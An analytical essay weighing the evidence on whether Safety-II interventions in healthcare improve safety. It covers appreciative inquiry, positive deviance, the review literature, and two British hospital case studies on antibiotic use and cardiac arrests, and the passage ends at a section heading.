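# Evidence on whether Safety-II interventions improve safety outcomes

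## What Safety-II claims and what would count as evidence for it

Safety-II is an approach to safety management whose supporters hold that organisations should learn from ordinary work that goes well, not only from accidents and errors. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out the idea in 2013, and hospitals, air traffic organisations and industrial companies have since adopted it in various forms.

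The people who write work instructions for a busy emergency department, for example, assume that there will be enough capacity for the patients who arrive. Often there isn't, because ambulances bring more people than usual, the hospital's beds are full, and patients who could leave have nowhere to go. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, De Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes how clinicians cope by ordering tests early, switching between patients while they wait for results, deciding who can safely wait, and borrowing space in an assessment unit. Incident reports would not normally record these adjustments, because nothing went wrong.

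### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel, in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), gave the name Safety-I to the traditional idea that safety means as few adverse outcomes as possible. Managers who hold that idea measure safety by counting the times it fails. A year later Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, filled in the picture for health care. Safety-I managers, on their account, "find and fix": something goes wrong, or someone spots a risk, and investigators look for the cause and then remove it or put a barrier in front of it. For this to work, a system has to come apart into components that investigators can examine separately, and each component has to be either working or broken. Hollnagel and colleagues think that is fair enough for machines. They reject it for people and organisations, whose performance is sometimes better and sometimes worse but seldom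 stops altogether. (Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, denies that Safety-I describes what safety engineers do at all, as Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, explains.)

Safety-II defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many everyday activities as possible turn out acceptably. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, it goes right 9,999 times, and a manager who studies only the failure ignores nearly everything that happened. The failure rate in hospitals is far higher, at a few percent of hospitalised patients according to Hollnagel and colleagues, or up to 10 percent by some counts, but successes still far outnumber failures.

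Much of the argument rests on a distinction between work-as-imagined, which is what designers, managers and regulators believe happens or think should happen, and work-as-done, which is what people actually do. They differ because nobody can write instructions for every situation, and because there are already too many instructions to follow. Some public health systems technically have more than 2,000 policies in force, and Hollnagel and colleagues argue that a system whose staff applied all of them all the time would shut down. Staff therefore adjust how they work. Most adjustments work and a few don't, so on this view success and failure have the same source. For example, ordering tests early keeps patients moving on a busy night, but if every doctor does it at once, the laboratory could slow down for everybody.

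Under Safety-II, investigators begin with how a task usually goes right. They pay more attention to frequent events than to severe ones, and after an incident they ask what was ordinary about the case as well as what was unusual. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that most adverse events are simple enough for the older methods, and they want hospitals to combine the two approaches.

### The four abilities

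Safety-II treats safety as an ability, which Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, had already divided into four. An organisation must respond to what is happening now, monitor whatever could soon affect its work, anticipate developments further off, and learn from what has already happened. Verhagen and colleagues illustrate these abilities with a hospital in the COVID-19 pandemic. Its managers monitor when they track admissions and staff sickness, and respond when they change rotas and move non-urgent services out of the building. They anticipate when they forecast the next rise in infections, and learn when they work out which measures helped in earlier waves, and why.

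The right mix of abilities depends on the organisation. A fire brigade, for example, needs to respond more than it needs to think about the distant future. Hollnagel also turned the abilities into a questionnaire, the Resilience Analysis Grid, in which people who know the organisation rate each ability from "excellent" down to "missing". He asks them to judge how the organisation typically works and to leave recent accidents out of the score. A good result therefore reflects informed people's opinions of the organisation and does not include injury counts.

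### Resilience engineering and its relatives

Several movements share these ideas, and people often use their names interchangeably. Safety-II came from resilience engineering, a research field that studies how organisations adapt to pressure and surprise. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, counts resilience engineering as a separate school and lists Hollnagel, David Woods, Sidney Dekker, Jeffrey Braithwaite and Jean Pariès among the people who developed it. The field took shape in the 2000s, and Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson published an early book on it in 2006. Leveson, one of the field's founders, later criticised Safety-II.

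Hollnagel coined the terms Safety-I and Safety-II, which the Safety+Health magazine article *Safety I and Safety II* traces to the 2013 paper "A Tale of Two Safeties". In the same year, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, published *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, which became the model for the 2015 health care paper. The EUROCONTROL paper opens by noting that 2012 had been the safest year on record for aviation. Aviation was a natural setting for the idea because it had few accidents left to learn from.

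Resilient health care is resilience engineering applied to hospitals and other care settings. As Iflaifel, Lim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Resilient Health Care*, "resilient" here refers to how workers, teams and organisations can adapt to changing conditions, not to an individual nurse's capacity to cope with stress.

Dekker introduced Safety Differently, both the term and the programme, in 2012. Dekker also coined "new view", according to a US health agency's note on *The 'new view' of human error*, and many writers now use that phrase for the whole family of related approaches. In *Employees* (2014), Dekker asks managers to see workers as a source of solutions, and criticises the paperwork that accumulates when managers see them as a problem to control. One example is a wildlife surveyor in Australia who had to wear a hard hat in treeless fields. Dekker still recommends a balance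 between bureaucratic control and workers' own management of safety. In *Safety II professionals* (2020), Provan, Woods and colleagues describe the general contrast as one between "centralized control" and "guided adaptability", and report that safety professionals find the competing theories confusing.

Human and Organizational Performance, or HOP, has different origins. Muschara (2021), in *Origins of H&OP in the Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, traces it to the response to the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident and to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US nuclear industry body. In 1997 the institute published five principles of human performance. One of them, that people can avoid events by understanding why mistakes occur and applying lessons from past events, describes learning from failure. Todd Conklin, who spent 27 years at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Vector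 Solutions (2019) that the institute's push for such a programme began around 2000. Conklin later popularised another five principles, which are also compatible with learning mainly from accidents. Psych Safety's *Human and Organisational Performance (HOP)* lists them: people make mistakes, blame fixes nothing, context drives behaviour, learning is vital, and response matters.

These differences affect what a result is evidence for. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020), by a critic at the company BSMS, groups Safety-II, HOP and Safety Differently as one "New-View", but its own table lists injury reduction as a purpose of only HOP and Safety Differently. A fall in a company's injuries after a HOP programme is some evidence for HOP, but weaker evidence for studying success, because the programme may have worked by removing blame or fixing equipment.

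### Three claims that need different evidence

Supporters of Safety-II make at least three claims, and an argument for one of them often passes for an argument for all.

The most modest Safety-II claim is that studying ordinary work helps people understand it better. Interviews, observation and mapping can support this claim directly. Verhagen and colleagues mention an experienced secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients on blood thinners before surgery, although this was not formally part of the job. When a treatment plan departed from standard practice, the secretary rang the physicians to ask whether they had meant it. No procedure included this check, so a manager who reorganised the office could have abolished it without knowing it existed. To test the claim properly, researchers would have one team read the incident reports and another watch the work, then compare which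 hazards and safeguards each team found.

A stronger claim is that acting on this understanding reduces harm. In 2010, Hollnagel offered an argument for it that does not rely on data. He argued that a thing cannot go right and wrong at the same time, so if more things go right, fewer go wrong, and a resilient organisation is therefore safe. This works only if the number of attempts stays the same. Suppose a surgical unit goes from 1,000 operations with 20 complications to 1,200 operations with 30. The number of operations without complications rises from 980 to 1,170, but the number with complications also rises, by half. The argument also counts all failures equally, though a hundred fewer delayed discharges would not make up for one more death. Hollnagel accepts in a later chapter, *RAG – the resilience assessment grid*, that a resilient organisation's abilities may not work when they are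 needed.

To test whether Safety-II reduces harm, researchers need to compare injuries, deaths or adverse events between people who acted on what they learned and similar people who didn't. Studies of ordinary work often fall well short of this. Many researchers have used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which maps the functions in a piece of work and how they affect one another, but Verhagen and colleagues observe that these researchers often struggle to show that the work improved.

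The most ambitious claim is that learning from success reduces harm more than failure-focused work does. A trial of this claim would have to give both approaches similar amounts of time and money. If some wards spend half an hour a week discussing what went well, the comparison wards should spend half an hour a week on incidents, because otherwise the extra time might explain the result. Such trials are difficult to arrange because hospitals already report and investigate incidents and can hardly stop. In most real settings, researchers can only find out whether Safety-II adds something to failure-focused work. That is the right test for the combination that Hollnagel and colleagues recommend, but a positive result would not justify replacing failure-focused work with Safety-II.

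Reinterpreting old successes does not help much either. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that the Michigan Keystone project, which cut bloodstream infections from catheters with a checklist and other measures, may have worked partly because teams adapted the checklist to their own wards. They may well be right, but the fall in infections fits equally well with the usual explanation that the checklist itself worked, so it is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

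### A ladder of outcomes

Studies of Safety-II measure very different things, which are ranked below from least to most closely related to harm.

| Outcome | Example | What an improvement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff opinion | Nurses rate the new meetings as useful | Whether anyone works differently |
| Staff wellbeing | Burnout scores fall | Whether patients or workers come to less harm |
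| Process measure | More prescriptions are correct | Whether the errors avoided would have hurt anyone |
| Safety outcome | Fewer injuries, deaths or adverse events | Whether the intervention or something else caused it |

Outcomes that fall short of improved safety can still have value. A hospital might reasonably pay for an intervention that only reduced burnout, but it shouldn't describe the result as safer care.

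Some proponents object to the top of the ladder. Hollagel argued in *RAG – The Resilience Analysis Grid* that resilience can't be measured by counting accidents, and Verhagen and colleagues find it paradoxical to judge Safety-II by adverse events or by how closely staff follow protocols. The objection to measuring protocol adherence is a good one, because a protocol is work-as-imagined and a sensible departure from it would count as a failure. The objection to measuring harm is much weaker. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite open their case for Safety-II with the number of patients whom health care injures, so it seems fair to ask whether Safety-II reduces that number. They also argue that Safety-II makes improvement easier to demonstrate, because there are so many successes to count. That is true of improvement in successes, but the surgical unit above shows that counting successes can reveal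 very little about harm.

Even measures of safety outcomes can mislead. The number of incident reports depends on whether staff feel able to report, as well as on how much harm occurs. Dekker cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which reported incidents and deaths moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.82. Serious harm is harder to hide, but it is rare, so yearly counts can vary a lot by chance. A ward that averages four serious injuries a year will, by chance, have two or fewer in about one year out of four.

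### Study designs

Suppose a hospital with twelve wards starts a weekly discussion of how staff coped when beds ran short, and wants to know whether fewer patients are injured in falls.

The cheapest option is a before-and-after study, in which researchers compare the same wards in the year before the discussions and the year after. There is no separate control group, so if the hospital also hired more nurses in the second year, the researchers cannot tell whether the discussions or the extra nurses made the difference.

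In a controlled trial, some wards start the discussions and others carry on as usual. New nurses across the hospital would affect both groups, so the difference between the groups is more informative. But if ward managers choose whether to take part, the keen ones tend to volunteer, and their wards might have improved anyway.

A randomised trial assigns the intervention by chance. Researchers usually have to randomise whole wards, because interventions such as team discussions involve groups of staff. The number of wards then matters a great deal. With six wards in each group, chance can still put most of the frailest patients in one group, even if the trial includes thousands of patients.

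A stepped-wedge trial suits managers who don't want to leave any ward out. All twelve wards eventually take part, but they start at different times, say two wards a month, ideally in random order, and those still waiting serve as controls. Because the discussions become more common as the year goes on, researchers need a statistical model to separate their effect from any decline in falls that was already happening for another reason.

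In all four designs, the staff know they are taking part in something new. This can easily make their questionnaire answers more positive, but it has less effect on whether a patient breaks a hip.

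## What the systematic reviews found

In a systematic review, researchers set their question and their rules for including studies in advance, search several databases, and report on every study that fits, which makes it harder for them to pick out the results they like. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well within healthcare* (Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues, 2025) is the review most directly relevant to Safety-II. The reviewers looked for practical tools that health care staff use to learn from success or from work-as-done, and asked what each tool had achieved.

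One systematic review searched eight databases in February 2023 and found 5,298 records. Of the 126 articles read in full, it included 22, which describe 16 different tools. Five of the 22 describe a tool without evaluating it empirically. The other 17 report research from seven high-income countries, including nine articles from the United Kingdom and three from the United States. None of the 22 concerns primary care.

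### What the 17 studies measured

Seven of the 17 studies aimed to understand work across one or more hospitals and did not test a change to it. In three British teaching hospitals, for example, researchers stopped staff in the middle of a blood transfusion and asked about the biggest or most recent difficulty they had faced, what they did about it, and how far their manager had supported them. Staff often couldn't fix underlying problems such as understaffing or poor technology, so they adapted the parts of the process they controlled. These findings support the modest claim that studying ordinary work helps people understand it.

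In another of the seven, researchers in London reread root cause analyses of "never events", serious incidents that hospitals consider preventable. They found 144 mismatches between the demands of the work and the resources available to staff, and the original investigators had proposed no action on just under half of them. This is a good reason to think hospitals could get more out of their investigations. But the researchers scored the reports partly on Safety-II's own idea of a good report, and did not check whether higher-scoring reports led to safer care.

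The remaining ten studies evaluated tools for a single ward or team. Six concerned written praise for colleagues (mostly under the Learning from Excellence scheme), three concerned debriefings or review meetings, and one concerned a short daily team reflection. The researchers relied mainly on staff surveys and interviews. A Dutch surgical team, for instance, changed its quality meetings to cover each patient's whole treatment instead of only complications. About 61 percent of those surveyed agreed that the meetings made them reflect on their own decisions, and 74 percent agreed that the new format helped them finish their administrative work.

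Birkeli and colleagues list only three studies with objective measures. One counted antibiotic use in a children's intensive care unit, another counted cardiac arrests on an acute medical unit, and the third counted incident reports in a Japanese hospital. Cardiac arrests are the only safety outcome in the 17 studies, because antibiotic use is a process measure and incident reports don't reliably measure harm.

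The reviewers also assessed the quality of the studies with a checklist that has five separate criteria for each type of study. All five qualitative studies did well, as did four of the five quantitative ones. Six of the seven mixed-methods studies, which combine numbers with interviews or similar material, fell short of the standards for at least one of the two kinds of research. A staff survey can meet every criterion for a survey without measuring whether patients come to less harm. The antibiotic and cardiac arrest studies both rated as high quality, which is a reason to trust their figures but doesn't establish what caused the changes.

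Birkeli and colleagues report that none of the 16 tools stands out as better than the others. They also report that few researchers looked at patient outcomes, and say future studies should. They disclose that one of the reviewers had previously introduced Learning from Excellence at work.

### Appreciative inquiry

Birkeli and colleagues left out three methods: the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), appreciative inquiry and positive deviance. They decided this partway through the review, after a trial run on ten articles, because others had already reviewed these methods and because two of them are older than Safety-II. The exclusion removed 26 articles, more than the review included. The excluded methods are also hard to separate from the included ones, since Learning from Excellence teams use appreciative inquiry to follow up the reports they receive.

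Leaving out FRAM probably matters least for the question of harm, since Verhagen and colleagues noted that its users often struggle to show improvement. In one study that Iflaifel and colleagues reviewed, researchers in Australia and Denmark used FRAM to bring a draft guideline closer to how staff actually worked. A better guideline could plausibly make care safer, but improving the guideline doesn't show that care became safer.

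Appreciative inquiry has a longer record. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of the impact of Appreciative Inquiry* (Merriel, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) covers 33 studies in health care, of which one was a randomised trial and nine were controlled observational studies. The trial, in primary care practices, showed no change in how well they delivered preventive services. Eight of the 33 studies reported patient outcomes, which the reviewers classed as positive in six and unchanged in two.

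That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Five of the eight studies measured whether patients were satisfied or carers felt involved, which are worth improving but aren't measures of harm. In one Indian study, satisfaction rose from 89 to 96 percent while the control group stayed the same. The three studies with clinical outcomes measured infections after childbirth, children's pain and the diagnosis of leprosy, and none found a statistically significant benefit.

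The infection study, also from India, is the most informative. Hospital staff shared stories of saving lives in childbirth, interviewed one another, and set themselves the goal of being "the best hospital for infection control". They then drew up action plans and discussed how to sustain them. Researchers followed 8,124 women. Infections fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percent in the hospitals that used appreciative inquiry, which would have looked impressive in a before-and-after study, but they also fell from 7.4 to 3.5 percent in the control group, which did not use it. The relative fall was slightly larger with appreciative inquiry (60 percent against 53), but the absolute fall was smaller (2.6 percentage points against 3.9). Merriel and colleagues say the study was too small to settle the matter, so it doesn't show that the method failed.

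Merriel and colleagues suspect that the published record is too favourable, because those who write up appreciative inquiry often ran it themselves and negative results may not be published. In the method's defence, they say that researchers usually have to choose an outcome before they can measure it, which may weaken an intervention whose supporters want participants to choose what to work on. This argument has some merit, although when the Indian staff chose infection control, researchers could still count infections.

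Outside health care, *Appreciative Inquiry in the Workplace* (Miglianico, Dubreuil and colleagues, January 2026) looked only for experiments and quasi-experiments. It found three, all comparing appreciative inquiry with problem-solving. They are unusually relevant to the claim that learning from success works better than learning from failure, but none of them measured safety.

- In a fast-food chain, researchers divided 330 managers at random among appreciative inquiry, ordinary problem-solving and no intervention. After two and a half years, retention was 30 percent higher with appreciative inquiry than with problem-solving. But the appreciative inquiry group attended workshops of three and a half days, and the published account barely describes what the problem-solving group did, so extra attention could explain the result.
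- At a small manufacturer, 36 employees worked in six teams. The appreciative inquiry teams ended with more confidence in their group, at 3.68 against 3.35 on the questionnaire. They had also started with more, and both sets of teams gained almost the same amount (0.39 and 0.38).
- At a transit organisation, 76 employees spent two to three hours thinking up ways to recognise good work. Those who began with stories of success produced 56 ideas on average and those who began with problems produced 50, a difference that chance could explain.

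### Positive deviance

Positive deviance involves finding people or organisations that do exceptionally well with the same resources as everyone else, working out what they do differently, and spreading it. Baxter and Lawton (2022), in *The Positive Deviance Approach*, explain that this is not quite Safety-II, because it focuses on exceptional performance instead of everyday work and rests on the assumption that exceptional results have particular causes which others can copy. They therefore consider it similar to Safety-I, except that its users find and spread the causes of success. If positive deviance works, that is evidence for learning from success in general, but much weaker evidence for Safety-II.

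Their best-known example concerns heart attacks. Under a US guideline, hospitals were supposed to reopen a patient's blocked artery within 90 minutes of arrival, but in 2004–05 fewer than half of patients were treated that fast. Researchers visited 11 hospitals that had reached the target and improved the most, and listed practices that might explain their success. They then surveyed 365 hospitals about 28 strategies. Only six were associated with faster treatment, such as letting emergency doctors call in the treatment team without waiting for a cardiologist. About 70 percent of hospitals that treated heart attacks joined a national campaign to spread these strategies, and by 2008 the number of patients treated in time had risen by 25 percent.

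Most projects skip the survey, but I think it is the most valuable part, because successful hospitals do many things that have nothing to do with their success. Even so, a survey can show only that a strategy is correlated with fast treatment. The campaign also coincided with national reporting and new financial incentives, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement it caused.

Baxter and Lawton also describe two controlled studies of infections. The first compared two similar hospital units in Brazil. The unit that used positive deviance nearly doubled its hand hygiene and had significantly fewer infections than the other. This is encouraging, but with one unit on each side, other differences between them could have contributed. In the second study, researchers chose three wards at random for positive deviance and three as controls. The intervention seems to have prevented a decline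 in safety culture, as measured by a staff survey, but infections did not differ between the groups. Six wards are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

The two reviews of this literature leave rather different impressions. Baxter, Taylor and colleagues (2015) reviewed 37 articles from 22 projects in *What methods are used to apply positive deviance within healthcare organisations?* They scored each article's quality as a percentage, and the scores ranged from 2.1% to 50%. Few of the researchers behind these articles included a comparison group, and most stopped once they had a theory about why the best performers did well.

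Kassie, Eakin and colleagues (2024), in *The use of positive deviance approach to improve health service delivery*, found 125 articles in a search that ended in June 2023. They conclude that health systems have used the approach to reduce errors and improve patient outcomes. At dialysis centres, bloodstream infections fell from 2.04 to 0.75 per 100 patient-months after an earlier set of measures, then to 0.24 after staff added positive deviance, so most of the improvement came before they used the approach. A regional programme in Ohio provides better evidence because it had comparison counties. In 2009–11, hospital admissions for diabetes, heart failure and high blood pressure fell by 106 more per 100,000 adults than in the comparison counties. But this was a broad quality improvement programme, and admissions for chronic disease are not the same as harm from unsafe care. Kassie and colleagues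 list bias and missing comparisons among the limitations of the articles.

### Reviews of resilient health care

Three further reviews cover resilient health care more generally, but they mostly address questions other than whether it works. Iflaifel and colleagues examined how researchers define and study resilience and what helps it develop. They reviewed 36 studies, of which 29 were purely qualitative and seven used mixed methods. They suggest that good team relationships and training help resilience develop, and they call for researchers to develop and test interventions.

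The other two are scoping reviews, which people sometimes cite as if they were systematic reviews. A scoping review maps who has studied what in a field, where, and with which methods. The search may be just as careful, but a scoping review usually doesn't assess the quality of the studies it includes, because its purpose is to show their full range. It can therefore establish that nobody has studied a tool in nursing homes, for example, but it is a poor basis for saying that a tool works.

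Haraldseid-Driftland, Dombestein and colleagues (2023) searched two databases instead of eight for their rapid review, *Learning tools used to translate resilience in healthcare into practice*. They found six tools, including a computer game in which players follow a patient through a hospital. Researchers had evaluated four of the tools with surveys of 9, 10, 107 and 151 respondents. The reported outcomes covered design, ease of use, perceived value and how often people used the tools. In three of the six papers, participants had trouble understanding the idea of organisational resilience.

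This review was partly preparation for designing a new learning tool, which helps to explain why the reviewers paid a lot of attention to teaching methods and little to harm. *Learning does not just happen* (Haraldseid-Driftland, Lyng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same group used the review's six papers as one of nine sources for the design.

Ellis (2023) reviewed 50 studies of how health systems coped with COVID-19, of which 39 were qualitative and only four were purely quantitative. The review identified eight capacities that seem to support resilience, such as coordination, leadership and awareness of risk. It also found that constant adaptation could wear staff out physically and emotionally, and that routine patient care suffered. A hospital that counted only its successful adaptations would miss these harms.

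The reviews are not independent. Four of the six tools in the rapid review are also among Birkeli and colleagues' 16, and Haraldseid-Driftland co-authored the COVID-19 review. Several reviews with similar conclusions about Safety-II tools may therefore be describing the same few small studies.

| Review | Subject and type | Search ended | Included | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birkeli and colleagues | Safety-II tools in health care; systematic | February 2023 | 22 articles on 16 tools | One study of cardiac arrests |
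| Merriel and colleagues | Appreciative inquiry in health care; systematic | December 2020 | 33 studies | Infections and pain, with no significant benefit |
| Miglianico and colleagues | Appreciative inquiry at work; systematic | Not stated | 3 experiments | None |
| Baxter and colleagues | Positive deviance in health care; systematic | September 2014 | 37 articles from 22 projects | No estimate; the review was about methods |
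| Kassie and colleagues | Positive deviance in health care; scoping | June 2023 | 125 articles | Reported falls in infections and errors; no overall estimate |
| Iflaifel and colleagues | Resilient health care; systematic | April 2019 | 36 studies | No estimate; study designs too varied |
| Haraldseid-Driftland and colleagues | Tools for resilient health care; rapid scoping | May 2022 | 6 articles | None |
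| Ellis | Resilient health care during COVID-19; scoping | August 2022 | 50 studies | No estimate; reports of strain on staff and routine care |

Publication dates make this literature look more current than it is. Birkeli and colleagues published their review in April 2025 but stopped searching for studies more than two years earlier, and none of the health care reviews in the table covers studies published after June 2023. Miglianico and colleagues published theirs in 2026, but the newest experiment they found dates from 2015.

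### Why there is no average effect

When several trials have tested the same thing, reviewers can combine their results in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose two hospitals run controlled trials of a weekly discussion about what went well. One finds 2 fewer falls per 1,000 patient-days than in its control wards, with a standard error of 1. The other finds 0.5 fewer falls, with a standard error of 0.5. The standard error measures how far a result could easily be off by chance. A common method weights each result by one divided by the square of its standard error, which gives weights of 1 and 4. The pooled estimate is then (1 × 2 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 0.8 fewer falls per 1,000 patient-days.

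Iflaifel and colleagues and Baxter and colleagues both considered a meta-analysis and concluded that their studies were too varied for one. A meta-analysis makes sense only if each study reports a difference between comparable groups and the studies measure roughly the same outcome. The Safety-II studies seldom do either. For example, reviewers cannot average a fall in one unit's cardiac arrests with the share of nurses elsewhere who say that morale improved. Statisticians can convert different scales into common units, but that helps only when the scales, such as two burnout questionnaires, measure similar things.

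Pooling the before-and-after studies on their own would not help much either. With enough studies, the pooled estimate would be very precise, but it would still mix the effect of the intervention with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. In the Indian maternity study, those other changes halved the infection rate in the control group.

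## Praising good practice: Learning from Excellence in British hospitals

The results of the Safety-II studies can't be averaged, so this section looks at two that Birkeli and colleagues rated as high quality. Both come from British hospitals where staff looked for examples of good care. Antibiotic use fell in one study, and cardiac arrests fell in the other.

The antibiotic project used Learning from Excellence, a scheme in which staff report a colleague's good work much as they would report an incident. According to Ideas Alliance's *Learning from Excellence*, the scheme began with a letter from Adrian Plunkett, a children's intensive care consultant, thanking hospital staff after he had been a patient. He later met one of them by chance and learned that nobody had passed the thanks on. Plunkett's unit at Birmingham Children's Hospital started the scheme in 2014. Two years later, *Learning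 from excellence in healthcare*, by Kelly, Blake and Plunkett, presented it as a new approach to incident reporting.

### From the form to the interview

A nurse who sees a junior doctor calm a frightened family while preparing a child for a scan can report it on a short online form. The doctor receives the nurse's words by email, usually within a day. A small team reads every report, picks the most instructive ones, and arranges a conversation based on appreciative inquiry.

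Birkeli, Deilkås and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Learning from Excellence in a postanaesthesia care unit*, describe a Norwegian version whose form has four questions: who did something excellent, what was excellent, what can we learn from it, and what can we do to make it happen more often? In the conversation that follows, the interviewer congratulates the person, explores what was excellent, asks what would make it more common, and discusses how to share it. The conversation took about five minutes in Norway and 10 to 15 minutes in the Birmingham antibiotic project.

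Hospitals that adopt the scheme keep their incident reporting, and Ideas Alliance reports that Plunkett is keen for the two to run side by side. Studies of the scheme therefore test it only as an addition to incident reporting.

### The Birmingham antibiotic project

Overuse of antibiotics makes bacteria resistant to them, but a doctor who suspects that a child has sepsis can't safely wait to be certain before treating. In 2017 the Birmingham unit, which had 31 beds, 370 staff and about 1,400 admissions a year, tried to reduce antibiotic use by praising staff. Staff were already filing 50 to 100 excellence reports a month, so *Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Jones, Isaac and colleagues, 2019) tested whether praise focused on antibiotic prescribing added anything to the existing scheme.

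Members of the project team checked four to eight beds a day for good practice, rather than relying on colleagues to report what they happened to notice. When they found a "gold-standard" prescription, or a new antibiotic that a child had received promptly, they filed a report praising the person responsible. From July to December they filed 554 reports and held 76 interviews. They also put some of the ideas from the interviews into practice.

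Jones and colleagues found that antibiotic use fell 6.5 percent compared with the same six months of 2016, from 2.15 to 2.01 doses per bed-day. This was slightly more than their target of 5 percent. Use of meropenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic, fell from 0.37 to 0.30 doses per bed-day. They also tracked how staff prescribed, gave and reviewed antibiotics from April 2017 to March 2018.

| Behaviour | Target of praise? | Result |
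|---|---|---|
| Gold-standard prescribing | Yes | Rose from 46% to 73% |
| Giving a new antibiotic within an hour of the decision to treat | Yes | No change (79%) |
| Recording the time of the decision to treat | Yes | No change (47%) |
| Written confirmation of a daily review | No | Rose from 36% to 66% |
| Verbal confirmation of a daily review | No | Rose from 38% to 65% |

Praise seemed to work for prescribing but not for recording decision times. Jones and colleagues suggest a dose-response effect, in which more praise produces more change. Only about 30 people prescribed on the unit, and they did it many times a day. About 300 people shared the task of recording the decision to treat, which came up less often. If the 554 reports had been split evenly between the two areas, each prescriber would have received about nine in six months on average, and each person in the larger group fewer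 than one.

The daily reviews don't fit this explanation well. Staff received no direct praise for the reviews, yet the reviews improved by 30 and 27 percentage points, about as much as prescribing (27). Jones and colleagues suggest that staff may have become more aware of antibiotics in general, or behaved differently because they knew someone was watching (the Hawthorne effect). Better prescriptions may also have helped, because they included a review date. If the review dates explain the rise, the praise could still have caused it indirectly. But if general awareness was enough to improve reviews by 30 points, it could have improved prescribing by 27 points without any praise. A better test of the dose-response idea would be to check whether individual prescribers who received more reports improved more.

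Being watched does not fully explain the results either. The bed checks began in April, three months before the praise, so the starting figures in the table already include some of their effect. The 2016 figures for antibiotic use include none of it, because nobody was carrying out the checks then.

Antibiotic use might also have fallen anyway. The National Health Service (NHS) required its hospitals to cut it every year, and a hospital-wide committee was working on this independently of the project. Jones and colleagues accounted for the seasonal pattern of childhood illness by comparing the same months, and the children in the two periods were similar in age, length of stay and mortality. But two half-years can't show how much antibiotic use normally varies. If it often rises or falls by 5 percent, a fall of 6.5 percent is unremarkable. Data from a similar intensive care unit without the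 project would have helped show whether the project caused the fall, but the study had no control group.

Counting doses can also mislead, because a child who switches from a drug given four times a day to one given twice a day receives half as many doses over the same length of treatment. During the project the hospital restricted one common antibiotic, piperacillin-tazobactam, so some children probably received other drugs instead. This could have raised or lowered the total number of doses. The restriction makes the fall in meropenem use more impressive, though, because one might have expected doctors to use more of it as a substitute. Jones and colleagues say that days of treatment per patient would have been a better measure, but that they lacked the resources to collect it.

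Even if praise caused the whole reduction, antibiotic use is not itself patient harm. Fewer doses should mean less resistance in the long run, but the project measured neither resistance nor medication errors. Jones and colleagues checked whether cutting antibiotics had led to more hospital-acquired infections and found no significant change, which is reassuring about the project's risks but does not show that children became safer.

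### The "save of the month"

The cardiac arrest study did measure harm. It took place in the acute medical unit of Wishaw General Hospital in Scotland, one of seven wards with the highest arrest rates in a group of three hospitals. McGregor, Chohan and O'Reilly (2017), in *Collaborative approach to reducing cardiac arrests in an acute medical unit*, report that the rate fell from 4.3 to 1.1 per 1,000 deaths and live discharges, a reduction of about 74 percent. (The 2025 review by Birkeli and colleagues misprints the first figure as 4.3 per 100, which would make the reduction about 97 percent.)

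Staff began the project by reviewing case notes for failures, and found that the sign of deterioration they missed most often was hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. They then looked at how people actually did the work. Doctors and nurses wrote each patient's target oxygen level in any of four places. The support workers who measured oxygen looked at only one of them, the observation chart, so they could easily miss that a patient had dropped below target.

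Staff agreed to write the target on that chart every time, and detection of hypoxia rose from 60 to 90 percent. They also put up boards outside the rooms to show when each patient's next check was due, introduced a checklist for responding to low oxygen, and began a daily briefing with the sickest patients.

The project also included a "save of the month". The team chose a patient whose care had gone very well, displayed the anonymous story in the staff room and discussed the case. In a later version, they also asked why the care had worked and used the answers to think of further changes. Staff said they appreciated the feedback and felt proud of their care, but McGregor and colleagues collected no data on whether the later version helped.

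They acknowledge that with so many changes it is impossible to say which mattered most. The arrest rate did not improve in the other pilot wards, which suggests that something particular to this unit was responsible, but that could have been any of the changes or the people running them. The timing doesn't help identify the cause, because the project started in July 2014 and the whole "baseline" period, from October 2014 to February 2016, falls within it. McGregor and colleagues mention that the team became more stable and worked together better in the last eight months, which might explain the delay in improvement.

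A fall in cardiac arrests can also reflect doctors deciding earlier that resuscitation would not help a dying patient. The study counted an arrest only if the patient received chest compressions or defibrillation and the resuscitation team attended, so these decisions would lower the count without preventing any arrests, though they may well be better care. McGregor and colleagues did not measure these decisions and say they cannot separate the two explanations.

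Cardiac arrests were also falling elsewhere in Scotland. *Reducing cardiac arrests for people at risk of deterioration in hospital care*, by the Scottish health improvement body ihub, reports an average of 17 fewer arrests a month in the country's acute hospitals, using figures from 16 hospitals between 2013 and 2019. The Wishaw unit seems to have improved more than this, because its share of the hospital's arrests fell from 26 to 11 percent. But if patient numbers stayed roughly constant, those shares imply that arrests in the rest of the hospital fell too, by about a quarter.

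Another Scottish unit had already worked to reduce cardiac arrests without a "save of the month". *Reducing cardiac arrests in the acute admissions unit*, by Beckett, Inglis and colleagues, describes a project that began at Stirling Royal Infirmary in 2011. Its three initiatives were a structured response to deteriorating patients, the analysis of adverse events, and better decisions about end-of-life care. McGregor and colleagues list it among the projects that reduced arrests.

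Later accounts of the Wishaw project omit most of these complications. In the Norwegian study from 2025, Birkeli and colleagues cite it as evidence that recognising excellent behaviour reduced cardiac arrests, a far stronger claim than the project can support. A better argument for Safety-II is that staff found the problem with the charts by watching ordinary work, although they knew where to look because they had first counted their failures.

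### What staff think of the scheme

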